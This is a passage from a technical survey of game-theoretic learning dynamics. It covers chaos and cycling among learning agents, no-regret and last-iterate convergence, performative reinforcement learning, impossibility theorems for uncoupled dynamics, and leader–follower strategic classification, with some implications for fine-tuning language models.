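| 0.03 | 9 | 0.20, 0.96, 0.69, 0.71, 0.69 | Damped swings around 0.7 |
| 0.04 | 12 | 0.20, 0.99, 0.76, 0.61, 0.82 | Alternates between 0.46 and 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 0.20, 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 | Chaos |

Adding agents has the same effect as raising the learning rate. At η = 0.03, fourteen agents with an influence of 1 each can settle, but a fifteenth raises u to 9.6, just past the limit. A single agent with the same total influence would also be unstable, so the number of agents matters only through their combined influence. The chaos proof covers only agents that start out identical and update simultaneously. Agents with different starting models or staggered updates might correct each other's errors less sharply.

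The proof builds on *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019), which derived the same formula for drivers choosing between two roads. Drivers on the crowded road all have a reason to leave it, and if there are enough of them, their combined move crowds the other road. When the equilibrium is an even split, the drivers end up alternating between two states. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves a similar result for roads whose delays rise more steeply with traffic. With any uneven equilibrium split, enough traffic leads to chaos.

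Chotibut and colleagues also prove that each road's average share of drivers over time exactly equals its equilibrium share, even during chaos. The alternating agents in the table show the same effect, since the average of 0.46 and 0.94 is 0.70. A run could therefore look converged in a training log that showed only average behaviour, although the problem would be visible in the drivers' costs. In the even-split case with heavy traffic, nearly everyone crowds onto the same road each day, and the average cost approaches twice the optimum.

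### A joint mixture can be stable while its models keep moving

Farina and Perdomo extend their mixture theorem to several players without any condition on how strongly the players respond to one another. Suppose each player uses a no-regret algorithm on the losses it observes over T rounds. To form the joint mixture, we pick one of those rounds at random and deploy every player's model from that round. In expectation, switching to a fixed model would then lower a player's average loss on the resulting data by at most R/T, where R is the largest regret of any player.

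The single-learner proof applies to each player in turn, so the bound does not depend on the number of players, but each player must still achieve low regret.

The theorem does not guarantee that any player's model stops changing, or that the final models are stable. It also requires all players to use checkpoints drawn from the same training round. Suppose two models share a tool that breaks if both use it at once. A model earns 1 for using the tool alone, 0 for not using it, and −3 if both use it. During training they take turns, so each averages 0.5. No fixed behaviour does better against the same history, because always using the tool would average −1 and never using it would earn 0. But if each model independently draws one of its own checkpoints, both use the tool a quarter of the time and the average falls to −0.5, which is worse than the 0 each would earn by never using it.

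A developer who deploys both models can coordinate the draws, but the joint guarantee does not carry over to a defender deployed alone, because its developer cannot choose which attacker it meets.

The theorem does not cover the agents that alternate between 0.46 and 0.94, because their regret does not go to zero. A fixed weight of 0.7 would have had a lower average error on the same data. Learning rates that shrink over time can restore the no-regret property, but Chotibut and colleagues warn that with many agents this may happen only after a very long chaotic period.

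### When the other learner changes what happens next

So far, each model has made one choice per round. In a conversation or a long task, a model makes a series of choices, and each one affects the situation it faces next. Reinforcement learning describes this with states, actions and transitions (the probabilities of reaching each next state). *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies whether a mixture of policies can still be stable when both the rewards and the transitions depend on the deployed policy.

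The answer depends on what stability means. A mixture is globally stable if no fixed policy would earn more in the environments that the mixture brings about. Future rewards count for less by a discount factor, which we call δ because γ already means curvature. The gain from switching from a policy π to a policy π′ in a given environment is

gain = (1/(1 − δ)) × the sum over states s of d′(s) × A(s)

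Here A(s) is the advantage of using π′ to select the action in state s and following π afterwards, and d′(s) is the discounted share of time spent in s under π′. Local stability replaces d′(s) with d(s), the same share under π. It therefore tests for improvements in the states π already visits. For a single policy, this is equivalent to requiring that no small change to the policy increases expected reward to first order.

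Mandal proves that a learner can reach local stability whatever the environment does. At each state, the learner multiplies an action's probability by the exponential of the action's estimated value, weighted by how often the policy visits that state. After T rounds, the bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but it grows with the square root of the number of states. With ten states, two actions and δ = 0.9, it takes about 35,000 rounds to guarantee a gap of at most 1 when the highest possible value is 10. In text generation, every different passage is a separate state, so the bound gives no useful estimate for a language model.

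Global stability can be impossible, as Mandal shows with an example called the survival chain, which the AI model Fable 5 generated. For example, suppose a policy must survive ten stages to earn a reward and picks one of two actions at each stage. The safe action always continues, while the unsafe action ends the attempt 20% of the time. There are two possible worlds, and the safe action in one is the unsafe action in the other. The environment always picks the world in which the deployed policy is less likely to survive.

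The learner does best by picking each action half the time at every stage, which gives a survival rate of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A policy that always picks the first action survives for certain in one world and 11% of the time in the other, and a policy that always picks the second has the same rates with the worlds swapped. In either world, these two policies average about 55%. Whatever mixture the learner deploys, at least one of them must therefore survive at least 55% of the time in the worlds that the mixture brings about, so no mixture is globally stable. But deploying that policy would not help, because the environment would switch worlds and its survival rate would fall to 11%.

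The chain has mixtures that are arbitrarily close to locally stable. They make each world appear half the time, so each action is equally good at any single stage, and the gain comes only from picking the same action at every stage. With only one stage, there is nothing to coordinate, and both kinds of policy survive 90% of the time.

This result is consistent with Farina and Perdomo's mixture theorem, because no algorithm can guarantee low regret in the survival chain. Survival over ten stages is a product of ten probabilities, so the problem lacks the convexity that standard regret bounds require.

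Mandal recovers a weaker form of global stability by limiting how far the transitions can move from a fixed reference environment. Let κ be the largest total change in next-state probabilities relative to that environment. The transitions may change abruptly within this limit, and the rewards may change in any way. A mixture can then reduce the global gap to a floor of at most δκ/(1 − δ)³, which is zero if the transitions do not change.

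The size of the floor is uncertain. With δ = 0.9 and κ = 0.01, the upper bound is 9 out of a possible 10, so it barely narrows the range. Mandal also proves a lower bound of δκ/(8(1 − δ)), about 0.011 here, and calls the floor unavoidable. But that proof covers only learners that see at most K/(24κ²) attempts, where K is the number of actions. The survival chain gives a floor without such a limit, but that floor is proportional to κ², so it is much smaller when κ is small.

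With two learners, local and global stability can differ even when the rules of the game never change. Mandal gives the choice of world to an opponent that wants the first player to fail. Suppose the first player picks each action equally often. Half the time it faces an opponent that makes the first action safe at every stage, and half the time one that makes the second action safe at every stage. This mixture is locally stable, but the first player could raise its survival rate from 35% to 55% by always picking the same action. A globally stable outcome exists, since the opponent could choose the safe action afresh at each stage, but local stability does not guarantee that the players have found it. Mandal obtains a global guarantee, again up to a floor, for potential games, in which a single shared function tracks every player's incentives.

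For language models, this suggests that mixing saved checkpoints has weaker theoretical support in multi-turn training than in single-turn training, although this is an inference from the theory and Mandal does not test it on language models. In single-turn training, the model gives one answer per prompt, and each token it writes is added to the text. Another learner, such as a grader or a rival, can therefore change the reward but not the transitions, so κ is zero. In multi-turn training, an attacker's next message or a helper's result becomes part of the state from which the model continues, so updating the other learner also changes the transitions.

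The same reasoning applies to testing a multi-turn model. If further training from the current checkpoint yields no improvement, the model may be only locally stable. A stricter test would also train new policies from different starting points, since a better strategy may require changes at several turns at once.

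## Why do learners with opposed goals circle, and what stops them?

In one of the simplest games between opposed learners, one sets a number x, the other sets a number y, and the first tries to minimise xy while the second tries to maximise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Starting from (1, 0), the second learner raises y. Once y is positive, the first learner lowers x, and once x is negative, the second learner lowers y until it is negative too. The pair therefore circles the equilibrium instead of approaching it.

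If both learners take gradient steps of size η at the same time, the update is

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx

When we square and add these, the cross terms cancel:

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²) × (x² + y²)

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01. A lap takes about 63 steps and leaves the pair 37% further out. Each step is at right angles to the line joining the pair to the equilibrium, so it always lands just outside the pair's current circle. With η = 0.01 the pair drifts out by only 3% per lap, but no step size reverses the drift. This happens because the slope for x is y and the slope for y is x, so neither learner's own position affects its next step.

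### Damping the rotation

A penalty on each learner's own position supplies the missing reaction. Suppose each learner also pays λ/2 times the square of its own number. The update becomes

x′ = (1 − ηλ)x − ηy and y′ = (1 − ηλ)y + ηx

and each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ηλ)² + η². With η and λ both 0.1, this is 0.9901, so the pair spirals inwards and gets a thousand times closer in about 1,400 steps. The penalty has to be strong enough for the step size. With λ = 0.01 and steps of 0.1, the factor is 1.008 and the pair still spirals outwards. Steps below 0.02 fix that, but even the best step size then needs about 138,000 steps for the same thousandfold gain.

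Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, use the xy game as a model of a pair of networks in which one generates images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. They show that extragradient, a method from the 1970s, damps the rotation without a penalty. Both learners take a trial step, measure the slopes at the trial point, and then go back and take the real step using those slopes. The first learner's update is

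x′ = x − η(y + ηx) = (1 − η²)x − ηy

This is the penalised update with λ = η, so the factor at η = 0.1 is again 0.9901. Here the damping comes from the opponent's expected reply. If x is too high, the opponent is about to raise y, which is a reason to lower x.

With a penalty, learners settle at a different point than with extragradient if the penalty pulls them away from the equilibrium. If the payoff is (x − 1)(y − 1) and the penalty pulls towards zero, the penalised learners settle at about (1.09, 0.89), while learners using extragradient settle at the equilibrium, (1, 1). A KL penalty has the same drawback, since it pulls towards the reference policy wherever the equilibrium is.

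In alternating updates, the second learner moves using the first one's new position, so y′ = y + ηx′. This keeps x² + y² − ηxy constant, so the pair stays on an oval around the equilibrium. Gidel and colleagues prove that the average position along this path converges to the equilibrium. The average of the path under simultaneous updates diverges, because the spiral grows faster than averaging can cancel it.

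Optimistic updates have nearly the same effect as extragradient but need only one slope measurement per step instead of two. Each learner uses twice the current slope minus the previous one, in effect guessing that the slope will change again by as much as it just did.

| Update, with steps of 0.1 | Squared distance from equilibrium | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | × 1.01 per step | Spirals outwards |
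| Alternating | Stays between 0.95 and 1.05, starting from (1, 0) | Oval |
| Simultaneous, penalty of 0.1 | × 0.9901 per step | Spirals inwards |
| Extragradient | × 0.9901 per step | Spirals inwards |
| Optimistic | × 0.9899 per step, after the first few | Spirals inwards |

Making one learner adapt much faster than the other can also change the path, and a later section takes up that case.

### Why no-regret learners keep circling

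Probabilities can't spiral off to infinity as x and y can, but they can still circle. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study a large family of no-regret learners. At each moment, such a learner plays the mix of actions that maximises its total past reward minus a regulariser, a penalty for concentrating probability on a few actions. With entropy as the regulariser, this gives the multiplicative update that Piliouras and Yu's agents use. In continuous time, the learner's average regret falls in proportion to 1/t, whatever the opponent does.

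Mertikopoulos and colleagues study two such learners in a zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. They prove that, from almost every starting point, the pair returns arbitrarily close to where it began infinitely often, so it never settles. This holds even if the two learners use different regularisers.

Matching pennies shows how this happens. One player wins if two coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Let p and q be their probabilities of showing heads. With entropy regularisers, the product

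p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)

stays constant. It is 0.0625 at the equilibrium, where both probabilities are one half, and 0.0225 if the players start at p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, so they can never get from one to the other. They pass through (0.5, 0.1), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) before returning to (0.9, 0.5). Over a full lap, each probability averages exactly one half.

The general proof tracks the learners by their accumulated rewards and combines two facts. First, a set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves, because the reward for an action depends on the opponent's mix but not on the learner's own. The set therefore cannot shrink to a point. Second, a measure of distance from equilibrium stays constant, as the product above does, so the set cannot escape to infinity. Poincaré proved in 1890 that motion with both properties keeps returning close to where it started.

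If the equilibria use only some of the actions, the learners gradually drop the others and then circle among those that remain. They can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium involves no randomising.

The penalty in the xy game stopped the rotation because it applies in every round and its pull never fades. Regularised learners still circle because their regulariser is applied only once, against a total reward that keeps growing, so it controls how quickly the learner moves but doesn't pull it anywhere in the long run. Likewise, a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy damps the rotation, while one towards the policy's own latest version only limits the size of each step.

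### When the final model does converge

When learners update in separate steps at a fixed learning rate, the circle becomes an outward spiral, as in the xy game. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove that this happens in harmonic games and that optimism turns the spiral inward. A game is harmonic if, for every combination of actions, the gains and losses from each possible switch by a single player cancel out when suitably weighted. Harmonic games include zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, and some many-player games whose rewards do not sum to a constant.

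In these games, under a mild further condition, the last iterate of the optimistic and extragradient versions converges to a Nash equilibrium. Its distance from equilibrium is at most a constant times exp(−cη²t), where η is the step size, t is the number of steps and c depends on the game. Halving the step size can therefore quadruple the number of steps needed, as in the xy game. Plain learners move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate when the players' rewards come from pairwise interactions.

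A penalty applied in every round gives the other main guarantee. Gidel and colleagues note that plain gradient steps converge at a geometric rate if the game has strong monotonicity, which extends strong convexity to several players. The quadratic penalty gave the xy game this property. With such a penalty, the last iterate converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, a 2026 paper, obtains last-iterate convergence in zero-sum games without regularisation by reviving a rule from Brown, von Neumann and Nash. This result holds only for zero-sum games, since the same rule can cycle in other games.

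These results assume that each learner sees the exact average reward of every action. Fine-tuning is closer to bandit feedback, where a learner sees the reward only for the answer it gave. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reports that if each player sees only its own loss, the distance from equilibrium can fall like t^(−1/2) for the average of the run, but no faster than t^(−1/3) for the last iterate in expectation, or t^(−1/4) with high probability. Ignoring constants, reaching a distance of 0.01 takes about 10,000 rounds for the average, a million for the last iterate in expectation, and 100 million with high probability.

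The paper gives an algorithm that restores the last iterate's convergence rate to t^(−1/2) if each player also sees the opponent's action, as in preference games, where a judge compares two models' answers. The algorithm updates rarely, and each update solves a regularised estimate of the whole game. This is practical when the payoffs fit in a table, but hard to imitate when the actions are all possible texts.

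### What no simple rule can do in every game

Outside zero-sum games, better damping does not guarantee convergence. A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's update depends on everyone's current strategies and its own reward function, but not on the other players' reward functions. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

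The proof uses three players in a ring, each of whom wants to choose a different action from the next player. A player earns *a* if it plays its first action and the next player plays its second, 1 if it plays its second and the next player plays its first, and 0 if they match. In the basic game, *a* is 1 for every player, and at equilibrium they all play each action half the time.

If player 3's value of a is raised to 1.1, player 3 is willing to randomise only if player 1 plays its first action with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, so this becomes player 1's equilibrium strategy. The other two players stay at 50%. Player 1's rewards have not changed, so an uncoupled rule must update player 1 in the same way in both games. The rule has to leave player 1 at rest at 52.4% in the altered game, so it must also do so in the basic game whenever the others are at 50%. The same argument applies to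 every value of a close to 1. Player 1 therefore cannot react to its own displacement from equilibrium, and by symmetry neither can the other players.

The 3 × 3 matrix of the players' reactions to small displacements therefore has zeros on its diagonal. A matrix's eigenvalues have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so here they sum to zero. Their real parts are the rates at which different patterns of error grow or shrink, and these also sum to zero. They therefore can't all be negative, as they must be for the equilibrium to attract nearby strategies in the sense that the theorem requires.

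The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that use only the current strategies. It also requires small errors to die out exponentially. Zero-sum games are an exception because a player who knows its own reward function also knows its opponent's. Hart and Mas-Colell give potential games as another.

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) study a two-player game with three actions each, in which the equilibria form a closed loop. They prove that no continuous, deterministic and memoryless learning rule for this game has exactly the equilibria as its recurrent points, even if the rule knows every player's rewards. A point is recurrent here if the players can return to it with arbitrarily small errors along the way. The loop has a hole, but the space of all strategy pairs does not. Such a rule would have to draw the whole space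 onto the loop, creating a hole without tearing the space, which is impossible.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that a simple rule, choosing one equilibrium and moving straight towards it, reaches equilibrium from every starting point in every game. This rule fails the theorem's test in the looped game only because it favours one equilibrium over the others in the loop. Milionis and colleagues therefore overstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that some starting points never reach equilibrium under any rule.

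The looped game is also degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact numerical coincidences, and Milionis and colleagues show that a suitable rule exists for every non-degenerate game. Their impossibility result for approximate equilibria doesn't depend on such coincidences. It holds for a set of games with positive measure and for tolerances up to about 0.09, when rewards run from 0 to 1. But to count as suitable in this result, a rule's recurrent points must be the entire set of approximate equilibria. A rule that always ended at a single exact equilibrium would fail this requirement, even though it would satisfy a developer.

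The straight-line rule is impractical because it requires finding the equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues prove a formal version of this objection. One step of the rule gives a line that passes through an equilibrium, and they show how to find any equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time. If the steps could also be computed in polynomial time for every game, then so could Nash equilibria, and P would equal PPAD.

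They also consider rules with a progress score that improves at every step until the players reach equilibrium. If both the step and the score were easy to compute in every game, PPAD would equal its subclass CLS, and most researchers think the two differ. More generally, they conjecture that if any convergent rule has steps that are easy to compute in every game, then P = PPAD. This remains unproved. A rule with easy steps might still need exponentially many of them, so it would not immediately give a fast way to find equilibria.

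### Escaping with memory, and the price

The Hart and Mas-Colell theorem depends on the learners having no memory. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) studies learners that keep extra internal variables, such as a running estimate of how their rewards are changing. It proves that for any isolated equilibrium in which every player uses all its actions, there is an uncoupled rule with memory that converges to it from nearby. That proof covers games built from pairwise interactions, and *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2026) extends the result to all finite games.

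The ring game shows how memory can both help and hurt. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) rewrites the game in terms of each player's bias s, which runs from −1 for always playing the second action to 1 for always playing the first. In the basic game, a player with bias s effectively earns −s times the next player's bias, so a gradient step of size 0.1 subtracts a tenth of the next player's bias from the player's own. If all three biases are equal, they shrink by 10% per step, but if they sum to zero, their squared distance from equilibrium grows by 11% per step.

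An optimistic update adds the latest change in the slope to the current slope, and in this game it still lets the squared distance grow by about 10% per step. Adding seven times the latest change looks further ahead and makes the squared distance fall by about 5% per step in the long run. But this depends on the size of the rewards:

| Rewards in the ring game | Squared distance per step, adding seven times the latest change |
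|---|---|
| Multiplied by 0.4 | × 1.02 |
| Unchanged | × 0.95 |
| Doubled | × 2.56 |

With smaller rewards the forecast doesn't reach far enough ahead, and with larger ones it overshoots. In their 2023 paper, Toonsi and Shamma prove that every gradient rule with memory fails in this way on some rescaled version of the ring game, where it does not reach the unique equilibrium. Their 2026 paper describes pairs of games in which any rule that is stable at one game's fully mixed equilibrium is unstable at the other's. A developer could therefore tune a rule to one training setup, but should not expect it to work on all others.

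A gradient rule can settle at some equilibria only if its extra variables are themselves unstable. One example is choosing at random when two players want to choose the same action. A learner with unstable variables could go wrong even against an opponent that never changed. Failing to reach this particular equilibrium is little loss, since both players do better by agreeing on an action.

Players can also stop circling by experimenting at random. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who do this and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomises, whenever the game has one. But this process is slow. In *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) note that the known rules of this type search exhaustively, with a player switching to a random action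 whenever it finds that it could do better.

They also prove that no cleverer uncoupled rule can always be fast, even if it uses memory and randomness and only has to get within a fixed distance of equilibrium. With n players and two actions each, some games need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with n. With two players and N actions each, the number grows at least as fast as some fixed power of N. The proof treats play as communication, since the players can learn about one another's rewards only by watching each other's actions. For a language model, N is the number of possible answers, so even a small power of N could be enormous. But these are worst cases, and the bound doesn't cover zero-sum games, where each player already knows the other's rewards.

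### What remains guaranteed

The most reliable guarantee in a general game, and the one behind the joint mixtures described earlier, is that if every player has no regret, the joint record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In these equilibria, no player would gain by committing to a fixed action before the shared random draw. Some uncoupled rules reach the stricter correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by deviating even after learning its assigned action. Neither guarantee conflicts with the impossibility theorems, because the shared draw coordinates the players in a way that a Nash equilibrium does not allow.

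A coarse correlated equilibrium can be a poor outcome. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an example in which the players use only strictly dominated actions, each of which is worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. The guarantee is much stronger in a two-player zero-sum game, because each player's average strategy approaches equilibrium play. If both learners had low regret in training, a developer could therefore deploy a mixture of the defender's checkpoints without coordinating with the attacker.

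Guaranteeing that the final model converges takes stronger conditions. It converges in zero-sum games if a penalty is applied in every round, and in harmonic games if the learners use optimism or extragradient. In other settings, most guarantees are local, meaning they cover only learners that start near an equilibrium. If each player's equilibrium action is strictly best against the others' equilibrium actions, it stays best when the others deviate slightly, so learners that start nearby return to the equilibrium. But Milionis and colleagues cite proofs that, in effectively all games, the regularised learners described above are not even locally stable at equilibria that require randomising.

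### From payoff tables to neural networks

Nearly all these theorems treat a strategy as a list of probabilities and assume that a player's average reward is linear in that list. The relationship between a network's weights and its output probabilities is far more complicated, and an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Gidel and colleagues point out that when the losses are not convex in the weights, an equilibrium between two networks may not exist. Their convergence proofs therefore assume convexity or its equivalent for games.

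The xy calculation also applies near a point where both networks' gradients are zero. The updates there are approximately linear, and the curvature of each network's own loss acts like the penalty λ. Upward curvature damps the rotation, while downward curvature amplifies it. However, this shows only whether training stays near that point. The point might not be an equilibrium, since a large change to one network could still improve its reward.

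Gidel and colleagues found that averaging and extragradient-style updates improved two standard measures of image quality by 4–6% over an earlier method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. This modest gain shows that the methods can help real networks, but image scores don't measure whether the two networks had stopped circling.

In language-model fine-tuning, extragradient would need a second batch of sampled answers for every update. Optimism would reuse the previous batch instead, but it doubles the current noisy slope and subtracts the previous one. This gives each update five times the sampling variance if the two errors are independent, though the next update cancels much of the extra noise.

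Most recipes already include damping, in the form of a KL penalty towards a fixed reference. If fine-tuning behaves like the xy game, the penalty has to be strong relative to the learning rate. With a weak penalty, the models may need far more updates to converge than a run allows, so a short run could end while they are still circling.

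## Does it matter which learner adapts faster?

So far, the learners in each pair have usually updated at the same pace. If one is much slower, the other has time to respond to each of its moves, so the slow one can become a Stackelberg leader. The order of moves matters in strategic classification, where people change their own data to get a better decision from a published rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that finds children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody will read.

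In their model, a designer publishes a classifier f that gives each person +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) based on the person's features x. The person can change x to y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected person changes their features only if doing so costs less than 2. The designer knows this and wants the final decisions to match the correct labels for people's original features as often as possible.

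Suppose, with invented numbers, that applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, those above 60 are qualified, and applicants will fake anything less than 20 points to get in. A cutoff of 60 then admits everyone above 40. A designer who foresees this sets the cutoff at 80, which admits exactly the qualified applicants, although those between 60 and 80 now have to fake points to get in.

A designer who starts at 60 and keeps refitting the cutoff to the latest data does worse. Applicants with true scores between 40 and 60 all report 60, so the designer raises the cutoff to just above 60 to reject them. They respond by faking slightly more, and this repeats until the cutoff reaches 70. Half of the applicants bunched at the cutoff are then qualified, so raising it further would not reduce errors on the current data. The cutoff is performatively stable, but it admits everyone between 50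 and 60 by mistake.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, nearly optimal algorithm for separable costs, which are costs of the form max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)). In a test on spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did little gaming and the cost model was only roughly right. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic, because for any two sets of features, changing one into the other must be free in at least one direction. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues show that a local optimum can also be hard to find.

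### A faster designer becomes the follower

Most of this literature assumes that people best-respond to whatever rule the designer publishes, as Podimata (2025) notes in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) instead lets people learn gradually. It divides time into epochs, and in each epoch the slower side updates once, then the faster side updates many times.

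If the designer updates the classifier more slowly than people adapt, each classifier stays in place long enough for people to learn their best response. The designer's loss then depends on how people behave after they have responded, so the designer is the leader. If the designer is faster, it almost fully retrains the classifier each time people change their behaviour. What people gain from a change then depends on the retrained classifier, not the one they saw when they made the change, so the people are the leaders. Zrnic and colleagues give the example of ride-hailing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would raise fares, and then logged back in.

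The reversal can benefit both sides. In one of their examples, a designer predicts an outcome from a feature by multiplying the feature by a weight θ. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that the outcome equals the feature plus noise, and that people can raise their feature by up to 2 units without changing the outcome. If everyone raises it by μ, people gain μθ, and the designer's loss, apart from noise, is

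½ × ( (1 − θ)² + μ²θ² )

The designer's best weight is therefore 1/(1 + μ²).

| Leader | Shift μ | Weight θ | People's gain | Designer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| People | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When people move first, they hold back, because a larger shift would make the designer rely less on the feature. If they can shift by at most 1 unit, the order makes no difference.

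This result assumes the population acts as a single player. In a large population, one person's shift barely affects the weight, so each person would gain by shifting the full 2 units. This problem matters less when the other learner is a single model.

Zrnic and colleagues also prove that neither side loses from the reversal in a version with logistic regression, where only people with negative labels can shift their features. They simulated this version with 100 synthetic data points and 50,000 epochs of 200 fast updates each. When people could shift their features by up to 2 units and 10% or 50% of the labels were positive, both sides clearly did better if people led. When 90% were positive, or the limit was 1 unit, the two orders have the same long-run losses, but both sides generally still did better over a finite number of epochs if people led.

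In zero-sum games, following is never worse than leading. In other games, either side may prefer either role.

### Being slow is not enough to lead

Suppose two firms produce quantities q₁ and q₂, and each earns its own quantity times (12 − q₁ − q₂). Firm 1's best response is (12 − q₂)/2, and firm 2's is (12 − q₁)/2. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If firm 1 commits first and firm 2 then plays its best response, firm 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁)/2, which is highest at q₁ = 6. Firm 1 then earns 18, while firm 2 produces 3 and earns 9. Unlike in the regression example, the leader gains at the follower's expense.

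Suppose both firms start at 4, and firm 1 learns slowly while firm 2 learns fast. What firm 1 learns depends on when it measures its earnings.

| Firm 1's quantity | Earnings while firm 2 still produces 4 | Earnings after firm 2 responds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 7 | 7 | 17.5 |

If firm 1 measures its earnings before firm 2 responds, it stays at 4, however slowly it learns. Even if it started at the leader's quantity of 6, it would cut production, because its best quantity when firm 2 produces 3 is 4.5. The firms would then drift back to 4 each, which is a stable point. If firm 1 waits for firm 2's response before measuring, it climbs to 6, because the slope it follows includes an extra term, q₁/2, for the effect of its output on firm 2's output and, through that, on its own earnings.

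Ordinary regret doesn't reveal the difference. If firm 1 always produces 4, it has zero regret, because no other fixed quantity would have earned more against firm 2's actual output. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) instead uses Stackelberg regret, which compares the learner's payoff with what the best fixed choice would have earned if the other side had responded to it. By this measure, firm 1's regret is 2 per round.

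The reversal in strategic classification also depends on this distinction. If people ignored the designer's retraining, they would shift by the full 2 units and gain only 0.4, even against a much faster designer. Zrnic and colleagues therefore assume that people have low regret when regret is calculated with the designer's reaction included.

In a smooth zero-sum game, a slow learner follows the same gradient whether or not it accounts for the fast learner's response. The fast learner is already at the maximum of its own reward, so a small change in its behaviour has almost no effect on that reward, or on the slow learner's, which is its negative. The gradient term for the fast learner's response is therefore zero, and a slow learner can reach the leader's outcome with ordinary gradients.

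### What two-timescale theory requires

The theory of learners with different speeds is called two-timescale learning. Suppose in each update firm 1 raises its output by a small amount v, and firm 2 moves a fraction b of the way to its best response. The best response falls by v/2 each time, so firm 2's lag settles at about v/(2b). As v/b goes to zero, the lag disappears, and firm 2's output becomes an almost fixed function of firm 1's.

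Standard proofs assume that the fast learner has a unique best response, which changes smoothly with the slow learner's choice. They also assume that both step sizes shrink over time and that the ratio of slow to fast goes to zero. For example, the slow steps might be 1/t and the fast steps 1/t^(2/3), where t counts updates. The fast steps are then 10 times as large as the slow ones after 1,000 updates and 100 times as large after a million.

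The xy game from the previous section shows why a unique best response matters. If the learner that sets x takes steps of size a and the learner that sets y takes steps of size b, each simultaneous update gives

bx′² + ay′² = (1 + ab) × (bx² + ay²)

The pair spirals outwards whatever the ratio of a to b. The second learner has no best response to approach, because a larger y is always better when x is positive and every y is equally good when x is zero.

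A penalty of λ/2 × y² on the second learner gives it a unique best response, x/λ. With small steps, the pair then settles if the first learner's step size, a, is below λ. If λ and the second learner's step size, b, are both 0.1, the pair settles for any a below 0.1, but it spirals in unless a is below 0.00025, which is 1/400 of b.

Ordinary fine-tuning is far from these conditions. When two answers tie for the highest reward, the best response is not unique. A KL penalty makes it unique as a probability distribution over answers, but many settings of a network's weights can produce the same distribution, and training may not find any of them. Training runs are also short, and recipes usually keep the ratio between learning rates fixed instead of shrinking it to zero.

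Outside zero-sum games, ordinary policy updates have a further problem because they score answers against the other model as it currently stands, like the firm that stays at 4. Zrnic and colleagues' slow designer avoids this by publishing a slightly altered model, waiting for people to respond, measuring the loss and adjusting. But the bound on its average shortfall is proportional to √d/T^(1/4), where d is the number of parameters and T the number of epochs, so it shrinks slowly. With all constants set to 1, bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes 10,000 epochs for one parameter and 100 million for 100 parameters.

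Other methods estimate the follower's reaction directly. *CoNav-UAV* (2026), which uses two large models to navigate drones, notes that these methods need a follower with a differentiable or known objective, a linear model, or a best response that the leader can query. Its models meet none of these conditions, so it updates them alternately.

### Language models as leaders and followers

A method labelled "Stackelberg" does not necessarily train its learners at different speeds. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes one leader–follower method, SPAC, that trains both players on a single timescale.

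The Stackelberg label also doesn't guarantee that the leader accounts for how the followers adapt. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a no-regret algorithm as the leader, which chooses the instructions on which a pool of language models compete. The models answer, judge one another's answers and train on the results, over eight rounds of 64 contests. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, the best version scored 7.4%, 2.1% and 5.2% higher in three pools of models than an earlier method that picks instructions at random.

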